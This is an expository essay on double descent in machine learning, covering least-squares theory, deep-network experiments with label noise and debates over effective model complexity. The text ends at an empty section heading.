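# Is double descent a robust property of deep learning, or an artefact of training protocol and of how model size is counted?

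## What is double descent, and what would make it an artefact?

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows. The peak lies near the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly. Classical statistics accounts for the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall. Researchers began to study the pattern in its own right around 2019, when neural networks with more parameters than training examples were already in everyday use.

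Some researchers consider double descent a robust property of deep learning. Others attribute it to the experimenter's choices: how long the models train, which optimisation method they use, whether some training labels are deliberately wrong, and whether the horizontal axis shows a raw parameter count or a better measure of what a model can do.

### Overfitting and the U-shaped curve

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function's outputs match the known answers, or labels, in a set of n training examples. Training error is the average mismatch on those examples. Test error is the average mismatch on new examples from the same source. Researchers estimate it with data they have kept out of training. For numerical answers, the mismatch is usually the squared difference between prediction and label. For classification,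 the error is the share of examples the model puts in the wrong class. A model overfits when its training error is low but its test error is high, because its parameters reflect accidents of the sample as well as the underlying pattern.

The usual explanation of overfitting is based on bias and variance. If we draw many training sets of the same size and fit one model to each, the expected squared error at a given input is the sum of three terms, as Lafon and Thomas (2021) explain in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*. Bias is the squared gap between the truth and the models' average prediction. Variance is the spread of the individual predictions around that average. The third term is the noise in the labels, which no model can remove. A model with few parameters has large bias because it cannot express the true pattern, while one with many parameters has large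 variance because it fits the noise in its particular training set. Together, these effects produce a U-shaped curve of test error against model size, with the lowest error at an intermediate size.

A rule of thumb followed from this. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote it from a standard textbook: "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". (Trevor Hastie, one of the textbook's authors, later co-wrote one of the main mathematical analyses of the exception.)

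A model interpolates its training data when it fits them with zero error. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model, under a given training procedure, just reaches near-zero training error. In ordinary least-squares regression, the threshold lies where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples. In a neural network, it also depends on how long and how well the network is trained. Lafon and Thomas therefore use effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit to near-zero error on average. The threshold is where the EMC equals n, the actual number of training examples, so longer training can move a network across it without adding parameters.

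Double descent has three forms, which differ in what is varied to cross the threshold. In model-wise double descent, the model grows while the data stay fixed. In sample-wise double descent, the number of examples grows while the model stays fixed, and, surprisingly, more data can make predictions worse. In epoch-wise double descent, the model and data both stay fixed while training continues for more epochs (passes through the training data).

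### From 1989 to the name

Researchers observed double descent decades before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and two co-authors trained classifiers on artificial data by linear regression and plotted error against the number of examples. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, as the number of features (input variables) goes to infinity, the error of this type of classifier falls as soon as the ratio of examples to features moves away from one. Skurichina and Duin reported in 1998 that adding features made of pure random numbers could improve a classifier exactly at the error peak. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data and obtained curves much like those that became famous two decades later.

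In two of these early studies, a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, showed no peak. Statistical physicists had derived the same smooth behaviour for a close relative, the perceptron of maximal stability. Whether a linear classifier shows a peak where the number of features matches the number of examples therefore depends on how it is fitted.

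Belkin and colleagues named the pattern in a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They reported the curve in neural networks, random-feature models and ensembles of decision trees, and argued that it was ubiquitous. They credited four earlier works with observing something similar in neural networks, including a 2018 paper by Spigler and colleagues that compares the transition to jamming, the point at which crowded particles lock into place.

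Their neural-network experiment was small by later standards. The networks had a single hidden layer of H units, giving 795H + 10 parameters, and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 4,000 images in ten classes. Fitting ten outputs for each image exactly should take about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, and the peak appeared there.

The training rules, however, also changed at the threshold. Below it, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, the step size shrank in stages, and training ended when classification error reached zero or after 6,000 epochs. Above it, the networks started from random weights, kept a constant step size and always trained for 6,000 epochs. Belkin and colleagues reused weights because small networks are sensitive to their starting weights, and without reuse a larger network sometimes ends with a higher training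 error than a smaller one. They also repeated the digit experiment with random starting weights at every size. The results scattered much more, but the double descent remained visible, so weight reuse alone does not explain it. The repeat does not clearly rule out the changes in step size and stopping rule as a cause, because they describe no comparable run for those.

### The peak in least-squares regression

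Linear regression is the simplest case in which the whole curve follows from a formula. Suppose there are n examples, each with p independent features of mean zero and variance one. The true answer is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance s². The signal strength r² is the sum of the squared true coefficients, and g = p/n is the number of parameters per example. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the training data. We want the excess risk, which is the expected test error minus the noise s² that no predictor could avoid.

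Least squares has a unique solution when p is smaller than n. When p is larger than n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, and they make different predictions on new inputs, so the test error is undefined until we specify which vector to use. The standard choice is the minimum-norm solution, which is the shortest of these vectors.

This choice is less arbitrary than it looks, because gradient descent from zero leads to it automatically. In linear regression, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, so a run that starts from zero can only reach such combinations. Exactly one of them fits all the labels, and it is the shortest coefficient vector that does. If the run starts elsewhere, any part of the starting vector perpendicular to all the training inputs stays unchanged, as the proof by Lafon and Thomas shows.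 So even in this simple setting, the right-hand half of the curve depends on training by gradient descent from zero, or an equivalent calculation, without early stopping.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the excess risk in the limit where n and p both grow large and their ratio g stays fixed:

- below the threshold (g < 1): s² g/(1 − g)
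- above the threshold (g > 1): r² (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1)

Below the threshold, there is no bias and all of the excess is variance. Above it, the r² term is bias and the s² term is variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains the bias term geometrically. The n training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional space. On average, this subspace contains a fraction n/p of the true coefficient vector's squared length. The minimum-norm solution sets the component outside the subspace to zero, so it loses the remaining fraction, 1 − 1/g.

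Both variance terms go to infinity as g approaches one because some singular values of the data get close to zero. Each singular value measures how far the training inputs, taken together, extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. When it is small, the examples hardly differ along that direction, so the labels provide little evidence about the coefficient there. An exact fit must still match every label, including the noise, and it does so by dividing by the singular value. Dividing ordinary noise by a number close to zero gives a very large coefficient, which then multiplies the features of every new input.

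Small singular values are a problem only near p = n. With many more examples than features, every direction has plenty of examples along it. When there are many more features, the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, and a modest coefficient vector can match each label separately. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes what goes wrong in between. Suppose we have p − 1 examples and add one more. Nearly all of the new example's length lies in directions that the earlier examples already cover, and only a small component points along the one direction still missing. The fit has to use that component to match the new label. In a stylised case where the earlier inputs are perpendicular and each has length p, the new example reduces the smallest singular value from p to about one.

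One concrete case has signal strength r² = 1, noise variance s² = 0.25 and n = 100 examples. The last column shows the expected squared length of the fitted coefficient vector, for which Hastie and colleagues also give a formula.

| Features p | g | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared length of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
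| 90 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

A predictor that ignores the data and always answers zero has an excess risk of r², here 1. Least squares does worse than that between about 80 and 133 features. Past the threshold, the risk falls to its lowest value on that side, 0.75, at g = 2, then rises back towards 1 as the fitted predictor shrinks towards zero. The large-sample formula slightly understates the risk near the peak. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives an exact expression for normally distributed features and any finite n. For this example, the expected risk is 2.50 at p = 90, 2.87 at p = 110, and infinite at p = 99, 100 and 101.

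The table shows a real second descent, but it has no practical use, since no model past the threshold comes near the 0.03 of the model with ten features. The comparison is a little unfair to the large models, because the formula keeps the total signal at r² = 1 for every p. Ten features carry the whole signal in the top row and a thousand carry it in the bottom row, so each row is a separate problem rather than a larger model of the same one. This is also why the table shows no first descent. The example isolates the peak and its cause, but it does not represent the choice of how large a model to train for a given problem.

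The same formula also gives the sample-wise form. Nakkiran fixed the number of features at 1,000, with r² = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, and increased the number of examples. By the formula, the excess risk falls to 0.19 at 900 examples and then climbs to 1.00 at 990, so ninety extra examples make it about five times higher. Simulations agreed closely with the theoretical curve.

All this assumes independent random features, and two papers from 2026 test how much depends on that assumption. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstructed global maps of sea-surface temperature from a few measured points. Their model had 100 unknowns, and they varied the number of sensors from 1 to 200 under all sixteen combinations of four yes-or-no design choices. A spike appeared only when a disturbance outside the model (measurement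 noise, or fine detail that the 100 unknowns could not represent) was amplified by an unregularised fit. It usually appeared near 100 sensors, but earlier in some combinations. With no disturbance, 100 well-placed sensors recovered the modelled part of the map perfectly. The mechanism thus carries over to real data with strong correlations, but the location of the peak is less dependable. Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design*, proved that the peak stays at p = n so long as a certain measure of correlation among the features grows more slowly than their number, but can move if it grows faster.

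### When the largest model wins

A second descent would matter little for deep learning if the test error always ended higher than that of the best small model. Whether it ends higher depends on what the added features contribute.

One route is misspecification, a mismatch between the true pattern and what the model can express. Suppose the answer depends on a very large number of features and the model sees only p of them. Adding features then brings in missing signal, which it could not do in the table above. The missing signal also behaves exactly like extra noise in the labels, so it raises the peak, and it would produce one even if every label were correct. Hastie and colleagues worked out the case where the unseen share of the signal shrinks as (1 + g) to the power −a. When the signal is stronger than the noise and a is small enough, meaning the features bring in the signal slowly,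 the lowest risk on the whole curve lies past the threshold. With r² = 1, s² = 0.25 and a = 1, their formula gives a minimum risk of about 0.94 near g = 6, which is only slightly below the 1.00 from always answering zero, though no model below the threshold improves on 1.00 at all.

The 2025 perspective article *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* describes double descent as bias falling steadily while variance rises and then falls. That description fits misspecified models of moderate size, but not the worked example, where bias rises from the threshold onwards.

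The case is stronger when features overlap. Hastie and colleagues supposed that the answer depends on a few hidden variables (twenty, in their simulations) and that each observed feature is a noisy reading of a mixture of them. Each added feature is then another reading of the same variables, and with enough readings the noise averages out. For natural settings of this model, the risk keeps falling beyond the threshold and approaches its minimum as the number of features per training example goes to infinity. Photographs and text plausibly also consist of many measurements of a few underlying causes, which is one reason to take the linear theory seriously as a guide to networks.

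Linear regression is only a guide to how neural networks behave. The two correspond closely in the "lazy" regime, where training barely moves the weights from their starting values. Outside that regime, a network learns its own features, and both Zhao and Hastie et al. warn that the linear formulas don't account for this.

The order in which features enter the model matters as much as what the features are. Belkin, Hsu and Xu considered 100 features, 40 examples, r² = 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If features enter in random order, the expected test error (noise included) is 1.04 with no features, infinite around 40, and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is the best. They then let the features enter in order of importance, with squared coefficients falling off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. They call this order "prescient" because it needs knowledge that nobody has in advance. By their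 formula, the test error now drops to about 0.12 at 14 features, and the second descent still ends at 0.67. The largest model is therefore no longer the best, although it is the same in both cases and only the smaller models differ.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu think random order better describes machine learning, where useful features are plentiful and individually weak, while prescient order is closer to a scientific study in which an expert chooses the variables. That seems right for networks whose width an engineer just doubles. Even so, the second descent is a property of a particular sequence of models.

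### Three claims in one word

People who call double descent an artefact may mean that the peak appears only under some training protocols, that the shape of the curve depends on which quantity is on the horizontal axis, or that the peak does not occur in ordinary practice. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The claim that double descent is an artefact of training protocol concerns everything the experimenter fixes besides data and architecture: the optimiser, step sizes, length of training, stopping rule and any regularisation (a penalty or other device that keeps the model from fitting too closely). The claim is already partly true for linear models, since the support vector machine shows no peak, and neither does least squares with a well-chosen penalty on the length of the coefficient vector. To show that it also holds for deep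 networks, one has to keep the data and model family constant, vary one element of the protocol at a time, and record training error at every model size.

Training error is easy to overlook, but a flat test-error curve is hard to interpret without it. If a protocol stops training before any model fits its data, there is no interpolation threshold in the range of sizes studied, and the theory predicts no peak there. A flat curve from such an experiment shows that the protocol avoids the threshold, but it is no evidence against a peak at the threshold. Whether to call the peak an artefact is also partly a matter of degree. The word is fair if the peak appears only under a peculiar protocol, but misleading if the peak appears under most protocols and disappears only after careful tuning.

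The claim about the horizontal axis can be tested without new training, by plotting the test errors of models already fitted against something other than a parameter count. Belkin and colleagues identified capacity with the number of parameters needed to specify a function in the class, and for tree ensembles they switched from counting leaves to counting trees at the threshold. A change of axis doesn't alter any model's test error, so the models near the threshold still perform badly, but it can change the order in which the models appear. If the largest models are simpler by the new measure than the ones at the threshold, they belong further to the left, and the peak becomes the right-hand end of an ordinary U-shaped curve. The claim therefore casts doubt on the second descent more than on the peak.

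In the worked example, sorting the table's six rows by the squared length of the fit, from 0.13 to 3.41, gives excess risks of 0.93, 0.75, 0.03, 0.25, 2.25 and 2.59, which form a U instead of a double descent. But a model with 150 features has a squared length of 1.17 and a risk of 0.83, while one with 40 features has the same squared length and a risk of 0.17. Across a full sweep of sizes, length does not determine error, and the U was partly luck in the choice of six points. Evidence for the claim about the axis should therefore come from a dense set of models and use a measure that the researcher had reasons to prefer before seeing the plot.

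Whether practitioners meet the double descent peak depends on how they train models, so laboratory curves alone cannot settle the question. Belkin and colleagues gave several reasons why practitioners might never see it. Engineers commonly stop training when error on held-out data stops improving, which keeps the model from fitting the training data exactly. Regularisation does the same. The peak is also narrow, so someone who tries four or five widely spaced sizes can miss it and conclude that bigger was always better. *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, a 2026 review, adds that the peak's position and height depend strongly on label noise, optimisation and inductive bias (a method's built-in preference for some solutions over others). A peak in an experiment with many deliberately wrong labels is therefore poor evidence about what happens with clean ones.

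It can even be unclear which side of the threshold a familiar network is on. Lafon and Thomas offer AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, or fifty parameters per image, as an example of a model large enough to fit its data almost perfectly. Belkin and colleagues multiply the number of images by the number of classes, as they did for handwritten digits, and conclude that the thousand-class ImageNet collection may need about a billion parameters. By that count, AlexNet has about five per cent of the parameters it needs and belongs on the classical side, where the U-shaped curve still applies. The network's training error under its original training protocol would resolve the disagreement, but counting parameters will not.

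## What did the first large deep-network experiments show?

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) was the first broad test of double descent on modern architectures, and many later arguments start from it. The researchers recorded both training and test error for networks of many sizes, so their plots show which side of the threshold each network is on. They presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2020 and published an updated version, *Deep double descent* (2021), in a statistical physics journal.

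### Networks and training protocol

The image experiments used two kinds of convolutional network, which slide small filters across a picture. One was ResNet18, a standard classifier with 18 layers and shortcut connections between them, and the other was a plain CNN with five layers. In both, successive stages have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and the experimenters varied the width k. An ordinary ResNet18 has k = 64. At that width, the plain CNN has 1,558,026 parameters and can correctly classify more than 90 per cent of test images on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training photographs in a hundred classes.

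The translation experiments used six-layer Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and varied the length of the vector that represents each piece of a word. The training data were 160,000 German-to-English sentences from TED talks (IWSLT'14) and 200,000 English-to-French sentences from the WMT'14 collection.

Most of the image networks trained with one of two optimisers, both using batches of 128 images. Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, ran for 4,000 epochs (about 1.56 million steps) at a constant learning rate of 0.0001. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ran for 500,000 steps, about a third as many, at a learning rate that started at 0.1 and shrank with the square root of the step count. By default there was no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The Transformers trained for 80,000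 steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues kept the training protocol the same at every width within each sweep of sizes. This avoids a weakness of the handwritten-digit experiment by Belkin and colleagues, where the step size and stopping rule changed at the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues picked these settings because they optimise well and need no tuning for each experiment, which makes it less likely that they tuned the protocol to produce a peak. This choice also means that they did not tune it for low test error, which an engineer would do.

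Many runs included label noise. Each image had probability p of receiving a random wrong label, which it kept throughout training, so a large enough network could memorise the label.

### The main figure

The main figure shows results for ResNet18s of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent label noise. They were trained with Adam for 4,000 epochs, using data augmentation (random cropping and mirroring of the images). As width increases, test error averaged over five runs falls, rises to a peak around the width where the networks can just fit the training data, and then falls again up to width 64. Test error in this figure is measured against noisy labels, so even a perfect classifier would have an error of 15 per cent. The other figures use the correct labels.

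A companion plot shows test error for every combination of width and training time. At 4,000 epochs, it shows model-wise double descent as width increases, and for a single wide network it shows the epoch-wise form as training continues. High test error forms a ridge across the plot because wide networks reach the threshold earlier in training than narrower ones. The blog post *Deep Double Descent*, by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, adds that the line where training error reaches near zero "exactly matches the ridge".

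Networks too small to fit the training data keep improving with more training. In networks that barely fit the data by the end of training, test error falls and then rises, so they do best if training stops early. Test error falls, rises and falls again only in larger networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an informal explanation. At the threshold, effectively only one network fits the training data, and forcing it to match wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. Beyond the threshold, many networks fit, and SGD tends to find one that matches the wrong labels without doing much harm to its other predictions, for reasons they say they do not know. They illustrate this in a blog post with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through noisy points on a cubic curve and stays close to the curve in between. A reader replied that the good fit depends on how the polynomial's terms are scaled,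 and that with equal scaling the high-degree fit overfits badly. They agreed, but noted that a degree-20 polynomial still does much worse. Even in this simple example, the depth of the second descent depends on a choice unrelated to the number of parameters.

### Where a peak appeared and where it did not

An appendix lists 24 settings. The table below merges those that gave the same result and differ only in noise level, augmentation or amount of data.

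| Data | Network | Optimiser | Augmentation | Label noise | Peak across sizes | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | SGD | with and without | 0% | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | SGD | with and without | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | SGD, weight decay | with | 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | Adam | without | 0% | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | Adam | with | 0% | no | no |
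| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | Adam | with | 5% | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | Adam | with | 10%, 15%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | several | with | 20% | not reported | yes |
| CIFAR-10, subsets | CNN | SGD | with | 10%, 20% | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ResNet18 | SGD | without | 0% | yes, in robust error | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | Adam | with | 0% | yes | no |
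| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | Adam | with | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN | SGD | without | 0% | yes | no |
| IWSLT'14, full and subsets | Transformer | Adam | without | 0% | yes | no |
| WMT'14, subset | Transformer | Adam | without | 0% | yes | no |

(The weight-decay row follows the appendix, although the caption of the matching figure gives 10 per cent noise.)

When the training data contained wrong labels, test error had a peak in all 13 settings with reported results across model sizes and in all 11 with reported results over training time. Without wrong labels, and excluding adversarial training, it had a peak across model sizes in six of nine settings and over training time in none of eight. The three settings without a peak across model sizes all use CIFAR-10, where the ResNets' test error levelled off near the threshold but did not rise.

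So the evidence for model-wise double descent is much broader than for the epoch-wise form, which these experiments never produced on clean labels. The 24 settings also amount to fewer than 24 independent tests, because they share four datasets and a handful of protocols. OpenAI, where some of the authors worked, was fairly careful in its announcement. It limited the finding to training without early stopping or regularisation, and said that without added label noise the peak is "smaller and easy to miss".

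### Replications

Later studies agree with the 2019 results on noisy labels. In the peer-reviewed paper *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) studied model-wise and epoch-wise double descent in image classifiers. They first trained with SGD at a constant learning rate, without augmentation, explicit regularisation or batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's signals during training), and then repeated the experiments with more common settings. Double descent appeared in both setups, so it does not require any of those three components.

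Gamba and colleagues also looked at how the networks behave around each training image. In small networks that only just fit the data, the loss changes quickly away from the image. Large networks fit more smoothly, and they predict a wrong training label throughout a sizeable region around the mislabelled image. This counts against the picture from the polynomial example, in which a large model confines each wrong label to a narrow spike.

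The replications differ from the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 without added label noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports a peak for five-layer CNNs, where the 2019 experiments found one with Adam but not with SGD. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), which presents the same CNN experiment, adds that double descent in ResNet18s is robust across noise levels, including zero. The 2019 ResNets showed only a plateau without added noise. Both papers suggest that CIFAR-10 already contains labelling errors.

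*Reproducing deep double descent*, an informal write-up by a newcomer to machine learning, supports the 2019 result and reports no double descent in ResNet18s trained on clean labels. It covers only seven widths, each double the previous one, so it could have missed a narrow peak between two of them. With 10 per cent label noise, widths 8 and 16 performed worse than width 4 at the end of training, while widths 32 and 64 performed best.

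Double descent on handwritten digits is also weak without label noise. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) found it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the MNIST peak was very small when the labels were clean. Oddly, networks below the threshold did better on MNIST when some of their training labels were wrong, so label noise does not simply raise the error at every network size.

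### When more data makes a network worse

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained Transformers on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentences of the German-to-English data. They measured perplexity, a loss that is lower when the model gives the correct words a higher probability. Models trained on 18,000 sentences generally had lower perplexity, but at some intermediate sizes they had higher perplexity than models of the same size trained on 4,000, despite having 4.5 times as much data.

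More data lowers the curve of loss against model size. It also shifts the peak to the right, because fitting more sentences takes a larger model. A Transformer that is well past the peak with 4,000 sentences can therefore be close to it with 18,000. Crossing the same threshold, where a model can only just fit its training data, produced the sample-wise peak that Nakkiran found in linear regression.

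For CNNs on CIFAR-10, the two effects only cancelled out. Doubling the number of images did not reduce test error over one range of widths, and even quadrupling it did not over another. More data still helped networks well below or well above the threshold.

These results refute the natural conjecture that if SGD works with n examples, it will work at least as well with n + 1. They are less worrying in practice because the translation subsets were small, the affected models were of an unfavourable size, and more data never hurt in these experiments when each run was stopped at its best point.

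### Effective model complexity and the general hypothesis

Effective model complexity (EMC) comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who wanted to put model size and training time on one scale. Their formal definition replaces near-zero error with a small tolerance ε:

EMC(T) = max { n : E[ Error_S(T(S)) ] ≤ ε }

Here S is a random set of n labelled examples, T(S) is the network that the training procedure T (architecture included) produces from it, Error_S is that network's error on S, and E is the average over draws of S. Their "generalized double descent hypothesis" then concerns networks trained on n examples of any natural kind of data:

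- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change to the procedure that raises the EMC lowers test error.
- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any such change also lowers test error.
- If the EMC is close to n, such a change may lower or raise test error.

The authors admit that this is loose. They don't define "sufficiently", and they don't fully understand what sets the width of the critical interval around n. They also have no principled way to choose ε and set it to 0.1 by rule of thumb, which is a generous reading of near-zero error. If 5 per cent of the training labels were wrong, a network that learned every correct label and none of the wrong ones would have a training error of 5 per cent. It would already count as past the threshold, even though the authors attribute the damage to fitting the wrong labels.

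*A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), a survey of the theory of overparameterised models, makes a related criticism of EMC. EMC depends on the data, the tolerance and the training algorithm, and it measures a procedure's capacity to fit examples, not the intrinsic complexity of a particular trained network. It gives little information about how well that network will generalise.

Nakkiran and colleagues regard this dependence as necessary. Classical measures such as Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well an architecture can fit random labels, do not depend on the true labels or the training procedure. They therefore cannot locate the peak, which shifts with label noise and training time. This argument seems right about the peak's location, but the survey's objection applies to any stronger use of EMC.

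### Can the hypothesis fail?

As stated, the hypothesis never requires a peak in test error. When early stopping removes the peak, the authors explain that the EMC never reached n, which is fair if the measured training error stayed well above zero. But even if training error reaches zero across the larger models, a flat test curve doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because near the threshold a higher EMC "might decrease or increase the test error". For the same reason, the three settings in the table without a peak are no evidence against it.

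The hypothesis does make predictions that an experiment could contradict. It rules out a rise in test error far from the threshold, on either side, so a peak must move whenever the threshold moves far enough. Away from the threshold, increasing the EMC should lower test error, whether by widening the network or by training it for longer.

Experiments have supported the prediction that the peak moves with the interpolation threshold. Data augmentation is a good test because it changes neither the number of parameters nor the number of original photographs. The crops and mirror images used in 2019 give up to 162 versions of each photograph, all with the same label, and a network needs to be larger to fit them. With CNNs on CIFAR-10, augmentation moved both the threshold and the peak to larger widths. If the peak depended only on the raw parameter count and the number of photographs, it would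 not have moved.

Nakkiran and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 images together with CNN width, with 20 per cent label noise, and the ridge of high test error again lay along the threshold. They then tried a simpler model on pictures of clothing, with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. This model's EMC is known in advance because it equals the number of random features, and test error peaked where that number equalled the number of examples. For the deep networks, their plots show that the peak and threshold agree, but they give no statistic for how closely.

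Label noise also raises the threshold. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 with Adam for 500 epochs, an eighth as many as in the 2019 experiments. Networks reached zero training error at widths above k = 9 with clean labels, and above k = 11 with 10 per cent label noise.

A newer test uses diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 photographs of faces. They paired each of the n photographs with m fixed noise patterns, giving n × m training pairs. The peak was at the threshold and moved to larger networks as either n or m increased. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, its position was proportional to n × m. Nobody had this way of moving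 the threshold in mind in 2019, so the result is more convincing than another run on CIFAR-10 would be.

### Size and training time are not interchangeable

The idea that longer training is just another way to raise complexity has held up less well. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, reproduced the epoch-wise curve for a five-layer CNN with 20 per cent label noise, but attributed it to parts of the model learning at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve over time. Adding two such curves with their lowest points at different times can give a fall, a rise and another fall.

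Their simplest example is linear regression with two features that contribute equally to the true answer. One has a much smaller variance than the other, so gradient descent learns its coefficient about 44 times more slowly. The fast coefficient starts to fit noise before the slow one begins to improve, so the total error rises, then falls again as the slow coefficient catches up. This happens with far fewer parameters than training examples, so the model never approaches the threshold.

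Strictly, the hypothesis covers only neural networks. Heckel and Yilmaz found that layers of the CNN and of ResNet18 also learn at different speeds, and that changing the step sizes of individual layers removed the epoch-wise peak. Variance in the CNN kept increasing throughout training, whereas in the usual account of model-wise double descent it rises and then falls. Epoch-wise and model-wise double descent therefore probably have at least partly different causes. Their account doesn't explain why the ridge in the 2019 plots follows the training-error line so closely across many widths.

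Adversarial training raises the same difficulty. The network trains on images with small changes chosen to make it fail, and its robust error is its error on test images altered the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s this way on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with clean labels and found a prominent peak in robust error as width increased. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, also found a peak across widths, using a different family of ResNets and a different limit on the changes to each image.

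Rice and colleagues, however, found that longer training only made their networks worse. In one CIFAR-10 run, robust error rose from 43.2 per cent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate to 51.4 per cent at the end. Error rose in this way at every width, although wider networks still did better. They concluded that size and training time have "separate effects", which is hard to reconcile with placing both on a single scale of complexity.

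*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) defends the common scale. It argues that adversarial training inherently adds label noise, since an altered image may no longer match its original label, and that the rise in robust error is the early part of an epoch-wise double descent. On this view, Rice and colleagues saw the rise but not the second fall. The defence is testable, but unless robust training error shows that the networks were still near the threshold, any rise in error over time could count as an unfinished double descent.

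Other work on adversarial training shows that the peak is sensitive to details such as the activation function. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found a peak as width varied in networks using the common ReLU activation, which sets negative signals to zero, but no peak in networks using SiLU, a smoother alternative. In linear regression, *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) showed that double descent persists and that stronger attacks shift the interpolation threshold.

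Test error can also rise with more data for reasons unrelated to the interpolation threshold. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) analysed a classifier for one-dimensional data. Depending on the strength of the attack, adding training examples reduced the classifier's error, produced double descent, or kept increasing the error. The classifier has so few parameters that the rise cannot come from barely fitting a large training set.

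### Rises far from the threshold

The hypothesis also rules out any increase in test error once networks are well past the threshold. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found such an increase and called it the "final ascent". They trained ResNet34s, each on a fifth of CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent label noise. With a weight decay of 0.0005, test loss followed an ordinary double descent. With a weight decay of 0.001, the loss rose again at large widths, so an intermediate width was best.

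On the full CIFAR-10 data and at the smaller weight decay, the final ascent appeared with 30 per cent label noise of a more realistic kind, in which the wrong label depends on the true class. More data weakened the ascent. On MNIST with 60 per cent noise, it appeared with a twentieth of the images but not with half of them. In the linear model that Xue and colleagues analysed, the part of the variance due to label noise keeps growing with width, in proportion to the ratio of noise to sample size.

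This is direct evidence against the second clause of the hypothesis, though not quite conclusive. The main plots show test loss, which can rise even when the network makes no more mistakes. Weight decay also limits how closely a network fits its data, so one would need to check that the wider networks had a higher effective model complexity (EMC).

Below the threshold, the diffusion experiments give a clearer counterexample. Urfin and colleagues found that test loss starts to rise when the number of parameters in their solvable model is comparable to n, the number of training images, regardless of m, the number of noise patterns per image. The loss peaks only at about n × m parameters. In common diffusion training, m is around 2,000, so the rise begins at about 1/2,000 of the model size at which the loss peaks. After the peak, the loss falls to a plateau above its earlier minimum, because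 the largest networks come close to memorising the training images. The original hypothesis was about predicting labels from independent examples, and noisy copies of one photograph are not independent. Extending it to this case would require a critical interval so wide that the hypothesis's first clause would have almost no content.

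## Does the peak need wrong labels in the training data?

In the experiments behind the best-known double descent curves, researchers deliberately mislabelled 10 to 20 per cent of the training data. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, test error only plateaued near the interpolation threshold. A peak appeared once 5 per cent of the labels were wrong. Critics can therefore argue that the researchers created the peak by corrupting the labels, and that engineers with correct labels need not expect one.

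### Peaks without added noise

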